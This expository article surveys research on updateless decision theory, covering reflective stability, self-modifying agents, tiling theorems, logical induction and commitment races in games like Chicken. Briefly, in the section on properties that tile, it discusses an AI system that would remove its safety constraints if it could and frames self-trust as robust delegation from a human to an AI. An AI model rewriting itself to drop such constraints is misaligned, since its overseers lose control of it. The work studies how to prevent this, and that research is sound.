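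A rule is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would not choose to replace it. The refusing rule is not stable, because an agent that follows it would choose to rewrite itself. An updateless agent would keep its rule, since it already does what the rewritten agent would do.

The argument depends on the agent considering the rewrite early enough, which for a logical coin means before it computes the digit. An agent that first thinks about muggings after computing a losing digit would see the rewrite only as a way to lose $100.

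### Bribes and threats

An agent can also have good reasons to rewrite itself that don't count against its decision rule. Suppose a predictor threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless the agent turns itself into some other agent X. Almost any sensible agent would comply, unless X would do even more harm. Likewise, an agent that values money would accept $1 million to become a two-boxer if it expected two-boxing to cost it less than that.

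Demski used the threat to argue that an agent can want to edit itself without being inconsistent. He tentatively suggested that an agent is inconsistent if it regrets in advance the decisions it will make after foreseeable changes in its beliefs that come from its normal operation. Seeing a coin land tails changes its beliefs in this way, so refusing to pay is a fault. If a predictor copies the agent and gives the copy a completely different prior, the copy's decisions don't show that the agent's rule is bad.

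Nesov's logical mugging is a borderline case. The agent computes the losing digit normally, but its reward depends on what it would do if the predictor gave it a false digit.

### Son of X

Researchers use "Son of X" to name the agent that would result if an agent with decision rule X could rewrite itself. A causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem would make itself a one-boxer if it could do so before the predictor made its forecast, because the rewrite would then cause the predictor to fill the box. Son of causal decision theory therefore one-boxes against that predictor, but it still two-boxes against one that made its forecast before the rewrite, since the rewrite can't affect that forecast.

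Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar limit in a problem they call retro-blackmail, in which the blackmailer bases its prediction on the agent's original source code. A causal agent could commit to refusing all such demands, but it reasons that its choice now has no influence on the instance of its program that the blackmailer studied, so it doesn't commit. Yet if it were the kind of agent that committed, that instance would commit too, and the blackmailer would foresee this from the original code and leave the agent alone. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a self-modifying causal agent would not converge on a satisfactory rule, and that evidential decision theory has a similar problem.

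Garrabrant was unsatisfied with the idea of starting with an imperfect rule and letting the agent find a better one, for two reasons. Predicting what Son of X would do is hard because it requires first working out what X would build. And if researchers had a good reason to like Son of X, they could probably describe it directly. Another researcher asked why anyone who trusts X's decisions shouldn't also trust its decision to build a successor. One possible answer comes from retro-blackmail, where the causal agent decides correctly by its own standard but still passes its blind spot on to its successor.

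For logical facts, however, Garrabrant argued that the successor and the updateless agent are the same. An agent has to compute something to choose a policy, but it can limit itself to a small amount of computation. Its policy then has to specify what to do for each possible result of harder computations, and a program that runs those computations and returns an action does this. Choosing a policy is therefore the same as choosing a program to run later with more computing power, which is what a limited agent with rule X does when it builds Son of X.

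### Handing control to a stronger agent

Garrabrant used this picture to explain why logical updatelessness is harder than ordinary updatelessness. In the usual models, an updateless agent already knows all of logic and later receives only observations. Before a coin toss, it can write down the policy "if heads, do nothing; if tails, pay $100". It understands this policy completely, and after the toss it only has to look up the line that applies.

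An agent that learns logical facts becomes smarter as well as better informed. Its early self can't list every mathematical result it might discover and choose a response to each, so it must hand control to a complicated program that it doesn't understand. It has to rely on that smarter program to pursue the early self's goals.

Garrabrant therefore classed logical updatelessness as a problem of robust delegation, in which a limited agent directs a more powerful one. In most applications, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI. The limited agent has control at first because it designs the other, but it may lose that control. For an agent to be reflectively stable, its past and future selves must never want different things. Garrabrant thought this required a single center of control throughout the agent's life, simple enough for the early agent to follow and still in charge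 of the much more capable later one.

### Properties that tile

Demski and colleagues studied this kind of trust in *Understanding Trust*, published in March 2025. They treat an agent as a series of moments, each making one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties trust their later selves in this way, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski gives one reason for wanting such results, which is that designers are effectively in a fight with an AI system if it would remove its safety constraints given the chance.

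In the formal model, a policy assigns an action to each observation. Some actions, called self-modifying, overwrite the policy's responses to other observations. Each of these has an imitation that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged, as when a robot pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. A policy's effective policy replaces every self-modifying action with its imitation and includes the responses that the modification would have forced. For example, the policy "rewrite myself today so that I pay tomorrow" has the effective policy "pretend to rewrite myself today, and pay tomorrow".

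The simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. This excludes cases such as a billionaire who inspects the agent's code and rewards only real modifications. Under this assumption, every self-modifying policy is as good as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

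Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this result because UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in one calculation, so it never has to trust a separate decision by a later self. They wanted a theorem that meets what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle: an agent should be able to trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do.

### Trusting a decision that has not been made

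UDT 1.0 is a better candidate because it chooses each response separately and can be uncertain about the others. But that uncertainty can give it a reason to modify itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice and forgets its first press in between, though it always knows which press it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other press is red, it expects $4 from pressing red and $2 from pressing green, so it presses red. If it could press green now and rewrite its other response to green, it would get $10.

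One theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. Under this assumption and the fairness assumption from the UDT 1.1 theorem, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues objected that the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes the agent believes its own decisions are good.

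Their main theorem reaches the same conclusion from five more detailed assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modifying action changes exactly one response, which can't be its own, and doesn't force further self-modifications.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth the same as its imitation, given that the policy already contains the response it would have forced.
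- **Faith in joint argmax.** When the agent knows only that another response will be the one belonging to the best pair of actions, it expects at least as much utility as if it knew which response that was.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the best response at the other observation, chosen on its own, is also the one belonging to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions the rule will select.

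Let $a_m$ be a self-modifying action, $\hat a_m$ its imitation and $\bar a$ the response it would force. Leaving out the observations, the proof is

$$E(u \mid a_m) = E(u \mid \hat a_m, \bar a) \le \max_{a,a'} E(u \mid a,a') \le \max_a E(u \mid a, \text{best } a') = \max_a E(u \mid a),$$

where $a$ ranges over ordinary actions and $a'$ over responses at the other observation. Fairness gives the first equality. The first inequality holds because no particular pair can beat the best pair, and the next one is faith in joint argmax. In the last step, the agent already expects its later self to choose the best response, so this condition adds nothing.

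The proof meets the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't need to know which response "best $a'$" is, though it must know or overestimate how good that response will be. Demski and colleagues compare the agent to a chess player who knows the value of the next move before finding it, and admit that this requirement almost violates the principle.

An appendix gives an earlier version, which assumes that learning one response never changes which action is best elsewhere. Both versions allow only very small self-modifications. Demski and colleagues expect to relax this limit but not remove it completely, because an agent can't learn in finite time whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea.

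These theorems all show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, so it could still modify itself when it is indifferent.

### Agents that learn logical facts

None of the 2025 theorems covers an agent that learns logical facts. They assume an agent that judges every policy by a fixed prior, and they don't show how it could calculate the expected utilities with limited computing power.

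Eisenstat had earlier proved a limited tiling result for an agent that uses a logical inductor. The agent's utility is a known function of its infinite sequence of actions, and the inductor's traders can see the actions taken so far. The agent eventually expects to gain nothing by handing control, for a fixed number of steps, to any efficient program that doesn't consult the inductor's prices. This result also relies on an assumption about how well the agent judges its own choices after it regains control.

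This agent learns logical facts, but the theorem leaves out the problems that make updatelessness useful. The agent's utility depends only on the actions inserted into the function, so a predictor can't respond to the agent's policy. The agent learns to two-box in Newcomb's problem, and the model can't represent counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. The proof also can't extend trust over a growing number of steps. An exposition compares the agent to a swimmer who believes they would reach a distant island if they swam steadily, but stays on shore because they aren't sure they would keep choosing to swim.

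An updateless version needs an account of what the agent observes when it computes. Demski and colleagues take the observation to be the agent's entire list of beliefs. But a sentence that states all the prices at the next stage is far longer than any sentence the inductor is currently pricing. Eisenstat's unpublished solution, Bayesian logical induction, assigns probabilities to these long sentences so that

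$$P_n(\phi \mid \text{the next price list is } Q) = Q(\phi).$$

Moving to the next stage then counts as conditioning on an observation, which partly restores the link between prior and evidence that an ordinary inductor lacks. But an inductor could also satisfy Eisenstat's conditions by being certain that its prices will never change, and it would then give every actual change probability zero. Demski and colleagues list further constraints, including Soto's proposal that if an agent believes a general statement, it should believe every instance of it, even those too long for the market to price. They conjecture that some combination would allow UDT 1.0 and a tiling theorem to work with logical uncertainty.

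### Later versions

Demski followed this work with *Communication & Trust* in 2025. It grew out of Garrabrant's suggestion about communication between instances of an updateless agent, according to abramdemski's notes on writing it. *Understanding Trust Project Update* calls it an incremental improvement. In the earlier paper, self-modifying actions are a separate class and always work. In the new one, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, as when a robot damages its processor while doing something unrelated.

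*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends the main 2025 theorem to an agent that combines Bayesian logical induction with the hypothesis testing of boundedly rational inductive agents. By the original proof, if the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most $\varepsilon$, it expects to gain at most $\varepsilon$ from modifying itself. Repeated testing makes the average error go to zero. Under further conditions, the average expected gain from self-modification also goes to zero. One version assumes that the agent's responses at different observations are independent and that one action is best whatever the other response is. Another drops both assumptions but requires the agent to keep trying every pair of ordinary actions, on a shrinking share of rounds.

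This is closer to the theorem that Demski and colleagues wanted, but a result about an average allows exceptions. If modifying itself looked worth 0.5 on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16, ... and worth nothing on the others, the average would still go to zero, even though the agent would see a benefit in modifying itself on infinitely many rounds. The proof also uses the prices of a single round to compare keeping the rule with changing it, so it doesn't cover an early self and a late self that disagree because the late one has computed more. The case of a successor with its own inductor remains open.

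In February 2026, Demski was still looking for an achievable next tiling theorem, according to *coherent care*. His mentor profile at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, says he has given lower priority to combining updatelessness with learning (*Abram Demski*). He now studies when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents AI progress. *What comes with cheap math?* describes a project of this kind with Anson Berns, in which Claude checks the results in the proof language Lean. These agents update on what they learn, so the work sets aside the conflict over logical updatelessness.

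### Locking in a policy

Policy selection has a kind of stability because the later stage follows the policy that the early stage chose. The early stage therefore has no reason to rewrite the later stage. This argument is informal and holds only from the early stage's point of view. A still earlier stage might have preferred another policy, and the later stage might regret having to follow this one.

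An agent that chooses one policy for its whole life can't reconsider a bad choice. Suppose it chooses before it knows how rare 300-digit primes are, and decides to pay in the mugging over whether such a number is prime. It then loses about $85 per offer, or $85,000 over 1,000 offers, even though its later stage knows how rare these primes are. In Demski's version, the mistake eventually ends because the early stage chooses again on every round.

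Demski and colleagues want an agent's early mistakes to matter less once it has better information. They illustrate this with a mugging that costs $10 after heads and can win $100 after tails. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips first. If it sees 20 heads in a row, the chance of another is 21/22. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same 20 flips, paying has an expected value of $100/22 - 10 \times 21/22 = -5$ dollars, so UDT 1.1 refuses. If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores the practice flips and pays, because paying has an expected value of $45 before any flips.

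UDT 1.1 thus uses later information unless it has a reason not to. An agent that treated computations the same way could correct its mistake about primes whenever ignoring the correction gave it no advantage. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to build one.

A related compromise is to let the agent revise some of its initial probabilities without fully updating on evidence. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* presents this as a way to combine the advantages of updating and updatelessness. Such an agent might accept that it was wrong about how common primes are but still pay after seeing a fair coin land tails. It would need a way to tell corrections from information it should ignore. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski allowed that the right theory might be reflectively stable without being fully updateless, or that researchers might have to give up reflective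 stability and find another way to get what they wanted from it.

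## Early commitment when several agents reason about each other

An agent that fixes its policy early binds its later selves and gives other agents a policy to respond to. This helps the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor, because the predictor can work out the early choice and fill the box. But that predictor has no interests of its own. If two agents both want to fix their policies early, each would like the other to be the one that has to respond.

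### Logical time

One agent can respond to another's decision even if both announce their decisions at the same time. Suppose the first decides after 100 steps of computation and the second after a million. The second can simulate the first and choose accordingly. Demski and others say that the first agent decides earlier in "logical time", an informal name for the order in which computations depend on each other. For example, suppose a chess player imagines moving a bishop, sees that this loses, and moves a knight instead. The imagined game comes earlier in logical time than the real move because the real move depends on it.

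Ordinary game theory has a similar idea. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out that game theorists call two choices simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. In an open-source game, each player leaves the choice to a program that can read the other player's program. Each program can try to base its choice on the other's, so neither clearly goes first.

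Logical inductors can also produce this kind of loop. An early stage can often predict a much later agent from its habits, while the later agent can simulate the early stage exactly. Demski didn't regard the loop as complete, because the early prediction might be wrong, so the later agent's actual choice always adds a little information.

### One early committer, then two

The game of Chicken shows why an agent might want to commit early. The payoffs below are adapted from *Open-minded updatelessness*, a LessWrong post by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin. The game is symmetric, so only one driver's payoffs are shown.

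| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −0.5 | −1 |
| Go straight | 0 | −10 |

Suppose Alice commits to going straight and Bob, who thinks for longer, works this out before he chooses. He can lose 1 by swerving or 10 by crashing, so he swerves, and Alice loses nothing. Swerving is Bob's best response, but Alice's commitment worked only because she could rely on him to swerve. If Bob had also committed to going straight before he learned anything about Alice, they would both have lost 10.

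Whether an early commitment looks worthwhile depends on the agent's beliefs at the time. Let $c$ be the probability that the other driver has already committed to going straight, and suppose that a driver who hasn't committed will give way. Committing is then worth $-10c$ on average, and swerving is worth $-0.5(1-c) - c = -0.5 - 0.5c$, so committing looks better whenever $c$ is below about 5.3%. If each driver puts $c$ at 3%, each expects to lose only 0.3 by committing, so both commit and they crash. An early stage of a logical inductor could easily assign such a probability.

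Daniel Kokotajlo described the general danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Agents that choose actions for their consequences can want to commit as soon as possible, and disaster can follow when they commit too soon. Soto has stressed that a driver can lose the race without seeing the other driver's commitment. Bob may discover that Alice has probably committed just by thinking about her incentives, and then he will want to give way. So he has a reason to commit before he thinks about her at all.

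In the comments on Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, two commenters discuss a case where an agent with more computing power loses at chicken. One doubted that thinking more could make an agent exploitable, and defined an agent that takes the action with the best outcome it can prove. In chicken, this agent swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. The other asked what a human should do against a version with enough computing power to simulate the human. The human should go straight, because the agent will foresee this and swerve. The first commenter agreed that the human would win, reasoning that a human who assumes the agent's axioms are consistent can predict the agent better than it can predict itself.

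### More options and less time

Demski argued in a 2019 post that updateless decision theory has no good way to handle such races. An updateless agent does well against agents that simply respond to it, because it can bully them or commit to ignoring their bullying. When two updateless agents meet, each tries to settle its policy before learning the other's, which Demski called "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

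A policy is also harder to choose than an action. In chicken, each driver has two possible actions but four possible rules for responding to the other driver's action. There are 16 ways to respond to the other driver's choice among those four rules, and 65,536 at the next level. An agent that wants to shape the other's reasoning has a reason to move up these levels, but it also has to decide quickly and simply enough for the other agent to predict it. As Demski puts it, two agents that try to choose policies early are in the same position as two that try to choose actions late, except that they have more options and less time to think.

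Policy selection has this weakness even though its later stage learns freely. The early stage can choose a policy that responds to what the later stage learns about the other driver. But if the early stage judges that policy too easy to exploit, it may choose "always go straight" instead, and the later stage will go straight even when it predicts a crash.

### How agents come to share an equilibrium

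Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes: Alice goes straight while Bob swerves, or the reverse. A driver who knows which equilibrium applies has no reason to deviate, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't explain how the drivers come to know which one applies. According to Demski, in most explanations the players learn it by playing repeatedly, in reality or in their imaginations. An agent that chooses its policy without looking at the other agent can't learn this way.

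Demski compares the updateless agent's early viewpoint to a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. A single agent can coordinate with its possible selves behind such a veil because they all share one prior. Two agents may not share a prior, so even if years of similar experience have led them to agree about the world, their beliefs may differ once each sets that experience aside. With logical inductors, two agents could have different wealthy traders at their early stages and expect different equilibria.

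Learning from repeated play is also a problem, because players can exploit the repetition. Bob could go straight every time until Alice learns to swerve. By the folk theorem, roughly stated, patient players of a repeated game can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves. In chicken, swerving guarantees a loss of no more than 1, so the players could settle into a pattern where Alice swerves on 90% of rounds and Bob on the other 10%, for average losses of 0.9 and 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues found a similarly wide range of outcomes for boundedly rational inductive agents.

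Agents that use logical inductors and update on everything tend, more or less, towards correlated equilibria when they learn about each other. In a correlated equilibrium, the players can follow a shared signal that neither gains by disobeying. In Chicken, for example, if a coin toss picks which driver swerves, each driver loses 0.5 on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. Repeated play makes cooperation possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the agents still have to reach the better one.

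### FairBot as a player of a repeated game

FairBot, a well-known agent, seems to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma without any learning. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do, and Löb's theorem turns this conditional into a proof that they cooperate.

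Demski interprets FairBot as a kind of learner. Logicians can calculate what such agents do by working through a series of imaginary rounds. In each round, a statement counts as provable if it was true in every earlier round. The first round has no earlier rounds, so every statement counts as provable and FairBot cooperates. Against a copy of itself, it keeps cooperating. Against a player that always defects, it cooperates once, sees the defection and never cooperates again. In the real game, FairBot does whatever it settles into doing in these rounds.

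This is Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player's first defection and then defects forever. On Demski's reading, even an agent that reasons only by proof coordinates by learning from a history, in this case a history of logical facts. He offered this as an intuition, not a proof, and was unsure how far it extends to logical inductors, whose prices summarize many similar cases instead of recording each round. NicerBot, which responds to the other player's probability of cooperating, is closer to what a logical-inductor agent could use.

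### Updating on logic but not on observations

Agents have to learn logical facts about each other to coordinate, so Demski concluded that being updateless about logic might not make sense, though he still favored being updateless about observations. To avoid treating the two so differently, he suggested building an agent that updates by default and *learns* when to be updateless. Agents that built their veils of ignorance from experience might have veils that match.

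In a later discussion with Soto, a commenter proposed accepting the division. An agent that always updates on computations never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so a race to commit can't push it to decide ever earlier. It would refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, but the commenter thought such muggings were rare. An agent that expected one could still commit in advance, for example by building another agent.

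Soto had two objections. First, philosophers have long doubted that anyone can sharply separate facts learned by reasoning from facts learned by observation. Second, an agent that gives up the advantage of ignoring logical facts may meet others that keep it. The commenter didn't see why such agents were a problem, and asked for a realistic bargaining case in which ignoring logical facts helps. Soto's examples had seemed to show that ignoring them leads to terrible decisions. The commenter's reply seems reasonable for an agent that can't tell which opponents it will meet, although the agent will sometimes give way to a bully.

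The forum user cousin_it thought that no strategy could be best in games with several players, because how well a strategy does depends on who else is playing. Demski agreed, but he wanted game theory to work like ordinary decision theory, which defines the best action given the agent's uncertainty even though no action is best in every environment. He wanted no special rules for reasoning about other agents. A commenter replied that game theory doesn't depend on how players reason, and describes the mating strategies of lizards just as well.

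### Soto's trade-off

Soto (2024) argues that an agent has to trade the value of using information against the strategic value of not responding to it. In the game of Chicken, a driver who sees the other's choice and responds optimally will never crash into a driver committed to going straight. But another driver who knows this can control the outcome by going straight and expecting the first to swerve. A driver who ignores the other's choice can't be exploited this way but risks a crash.

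Yudkowsky pointed out that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, except in odd cases where someone punishes an agent merely for having learned something. In the race to commit, this means Bob can safely find out that Alice has committed, as long as he is prepared to go straight anyway. Soto replied that two updateless agents with different priors may still make different choices in advance about which facts should affect their actions. They can then crash even if both know everything about each other by that time.

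The agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would depend on what it had learned, including that the other driver had committed.

Another commenter thought that updateless agents couldn't race to commit, because each agent's program already determines its decision and thinking only reveals it. Soto replied that the agents don't know those decisions while they are still thinking. If Alice believes that going straight makes Bob more likely to swerve, perhaps because he is simulating her, she has a reason to stop thinking and go straight.

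Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto doubts this because the problem becomes harder as the agents become more capable. A more powerful Go program can beat a human more easily, but it can't beat an exact copy of itself more easily. More capable agents may find better ways both to cooperate and to take a larger share. Soto thinks that most deliberation will probably be safe in practice, but gives less than even odds that most superintelligent AIs will easily avoid commitment races.

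It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better in the long run. An agent that commits early bets heavily that its prior is right, and a few bad crashes could ruin it. One that always responds avoids crashes but might lose most of its resources to bullies.

### Commitments as sets of facts

Most agents would want something between ignoring everything and responding to everything. Soto represents each possible commitment as a set of facts on which the agent will not update. An agent updates on a fact if some action it takes would have been different had the fact been different. Suppose Alice might learn that Bob has thrown away his steering wheel, that his brakes have failed, and that the road ahead is closed. She has eight commitments to choose from, ranging from ignoring none of these facts to ignoring all three. She might decide to ignore the steering wheel but respond to the other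 two.

Committing to ignore both the steering wheel and the brakes is stricter than committing to ignore the steering wheel alone, but ignoring only the steering wheel is neither stricter nor looser than ignoring only the brakes. Updatelessness therefore has no single scale on which an agent could look for the right point. But policy selection offers only one scale, since the designer can move the early stage forwards or backwards but can't have it learn some facts and skip others.

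An agent that might learn infinitely many facts can't list the ones it will ignore, so it has to commit to a program that sorts them. It may not know in advance how the program will treat every fact, and in working this out it may learn things it would have wanted to ignore. A simple program might block any message that mentions commitments. A more capable one could run a copy of the agent's whole reasoning on each fact, but then the copy has learned the fact and may already be responding to it. Facts can also be linked, as when Bob's failure to slow down is evidence about both his steering wheel and his brakes. Soto concluded that refining this description would do little to show which commitments an agent should make.

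The choice would be easier if the agent could foresee every use of a fact. If Alice knew that a digit of pi would be useful only for answering a quiz question, she could commit to computing it for the quiz and forgetting it afterwards. But an agent that commits early may never have thought of the situations in which the commitment will matter.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

Open-minded updatelessness is meant for this case. When the agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of that possibility at the start. From then on, it follows the policy that is best under this revised prior. This differs from ordinary updating, in which an agent changes the probabilities of possibilities it has already considered.

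Macé and colleagues illustrate early commitment with a version of the game of chicken. Alice faces a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly and chooses the best response. She observes the predictor's move before making her own. If her policy is to go straight whatever she sees, the predictor swerves and she loses nothing. She adopts that policy, but then sees the predictor go straight. It occurs to her only now that some predictors might be reckless and go straight whatever her policy is.

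Let $p$ be the probability she thinks she should have given to a reckless predictor at the start.

| Alice's response to a predictor who goes straight | Against a normal predictor | Against a reckless one | Average if $p$ is 5% | Average if $p$ is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An agent that updated on the predictor's move would swerve to avoid the crash, whatever the value of $p$. A closed-minded agent would ignore the new possibility and go straight. An open-minded Alice swerves only if $p$ is above 10%. If $p$ is 5%, she goes straight and accepts that she may crash.

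If $p$ is 20%, a normal predictor can exploit this by going straight on purpose, so that Alice will think of reckless predictors and swerve. Against this predictor, a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues also define a version that refuses to change its policy when that would allow this kind of exploitation, but in this example it loses 2 on average instead of 1. They show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the revised prior. They prefer the exploitable version because the other may do badly by its own revised beliefs.

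An open-minded agent might still choose to stop revising its policy. Other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

The approach also needs a rule for setting the revised prior, and Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty aside. This is a large gap for a logical inductor, because at each stage it can assign probabilities to statements that it didn't cover at earlier stages. The agent would have to decide which of its discoveries are new possibilities and which are ordinary results, such as a digit of pi, that it should ignore.

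Demski defended the general idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Soto thinks it explores useful kinds of partial commitment without removing the trade-off. In reply, a commenter argued that an agent that knows a specific reason why staying open-minded would be harmful can stop under its own rule. Without such a reason, the commenter argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded does more harm than good.

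### Agreeing on a joint policy

Another commenter on Soto's argument suggested that agents should choose joint policies, which specify what every agent will do. In chicken, each driver would first propose a fair arrangement, such as a coin toss to decide who swerves. If one driver had instead committed to going straight, the other would sometimes go straight too, just often enough that the first driver would gain nothing by committing.

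With the payoffs above, each driver loses 0.5 on average from the coin toss. If the agent goes straight against a bully 6% of the time, the bully loses $0.06 \times 10 = 0.6$ on average, which is more than it would lose with the coin toss. The agent loses $0.06 \times 10 + 0.94 \times 1 = 1.54$, compared with 1 if it always gave way. The extra loss of 0.54 is moderate, but the agent benefits from this policy only if bullies can foresee the punishment and respond to it. Soto also pointed out that another agent might have a different idea of fairness and punish agents whose idea is too far from its own. The agents would then have to agree on what is fair, which is another equilibrium selection problem.

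Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can reason about each other. A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that updateless policy selection is the best way to use coordination that already exists, such as that between an agent's possible selves, but doesn't help separate agents start coordinating. To start, they need to make a logical update by letting some shared computation influence their policies, as if they were signing a contract. The contract can then itself be an updateless agent that chooses a policy for all of them. This approach is promising, but the comment is only a sketch and doesn't explain how agents that know little about each other would find the same contract.

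*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that an agent could resist another agent's influence by not simulating that agent before committing. The author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that if both sides race and their commitments conflict slightly, the solution can keep the conflict from escalating into disaster.

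### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a paper by researchers at Google and several universities, approaches mutual prediction through learning. Its agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, and it predicts its own actions along with everything else. The agent cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma because its choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Two agents that knew they were exact copies would likewise both swerve in chicken, since the only other outcome they could expect is a crash.

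In classical game theory, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that agents that don't include themselves in their predictions come close to playing a Nash equilibrium in repeated games, if they are Bayesian and maximize expected utility. The result requires each agent's prior to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to what the other agents really do.

This requirement is hard to meet. Suppose Alice has a list of the policies that Bob might follow, and Bob's actual policy isn't on it. Adding his policy changes her beliefs, which may change her own best policy to one that isn't on Bob's list. If he adds it to his list, his best policy may change too, and so on. From the start, the lists have to contain the policies of agents that reason with those same lists.

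The 2025 work proves that a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor exists and can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use it. Its prior gives more weight to universes with short descriptions. Since a universe with similar agents is shorter to describe than one with unrelated agents, an agent using the predictor expects from the start to be somewhat similar to the others. A researcher who works on a related construction places this predictor about halfway between that construction and logical induction.

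When the grain-of-truth condition holds, the self-predicting agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. Under further conditions, those beliefs match the real similarities between the agents, which allows forms of cooperation that a Nash equilibrium excludes.

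These agents can predict each other without an endless regress, which Demski's updateless agents could not do in 2019. But the convergence theorem doesn't select a good equilibrium, and the agents update on everything they learn. So in a game of Chicken, an agent that became sure an unrelated driver had committed to going straight would swerve.
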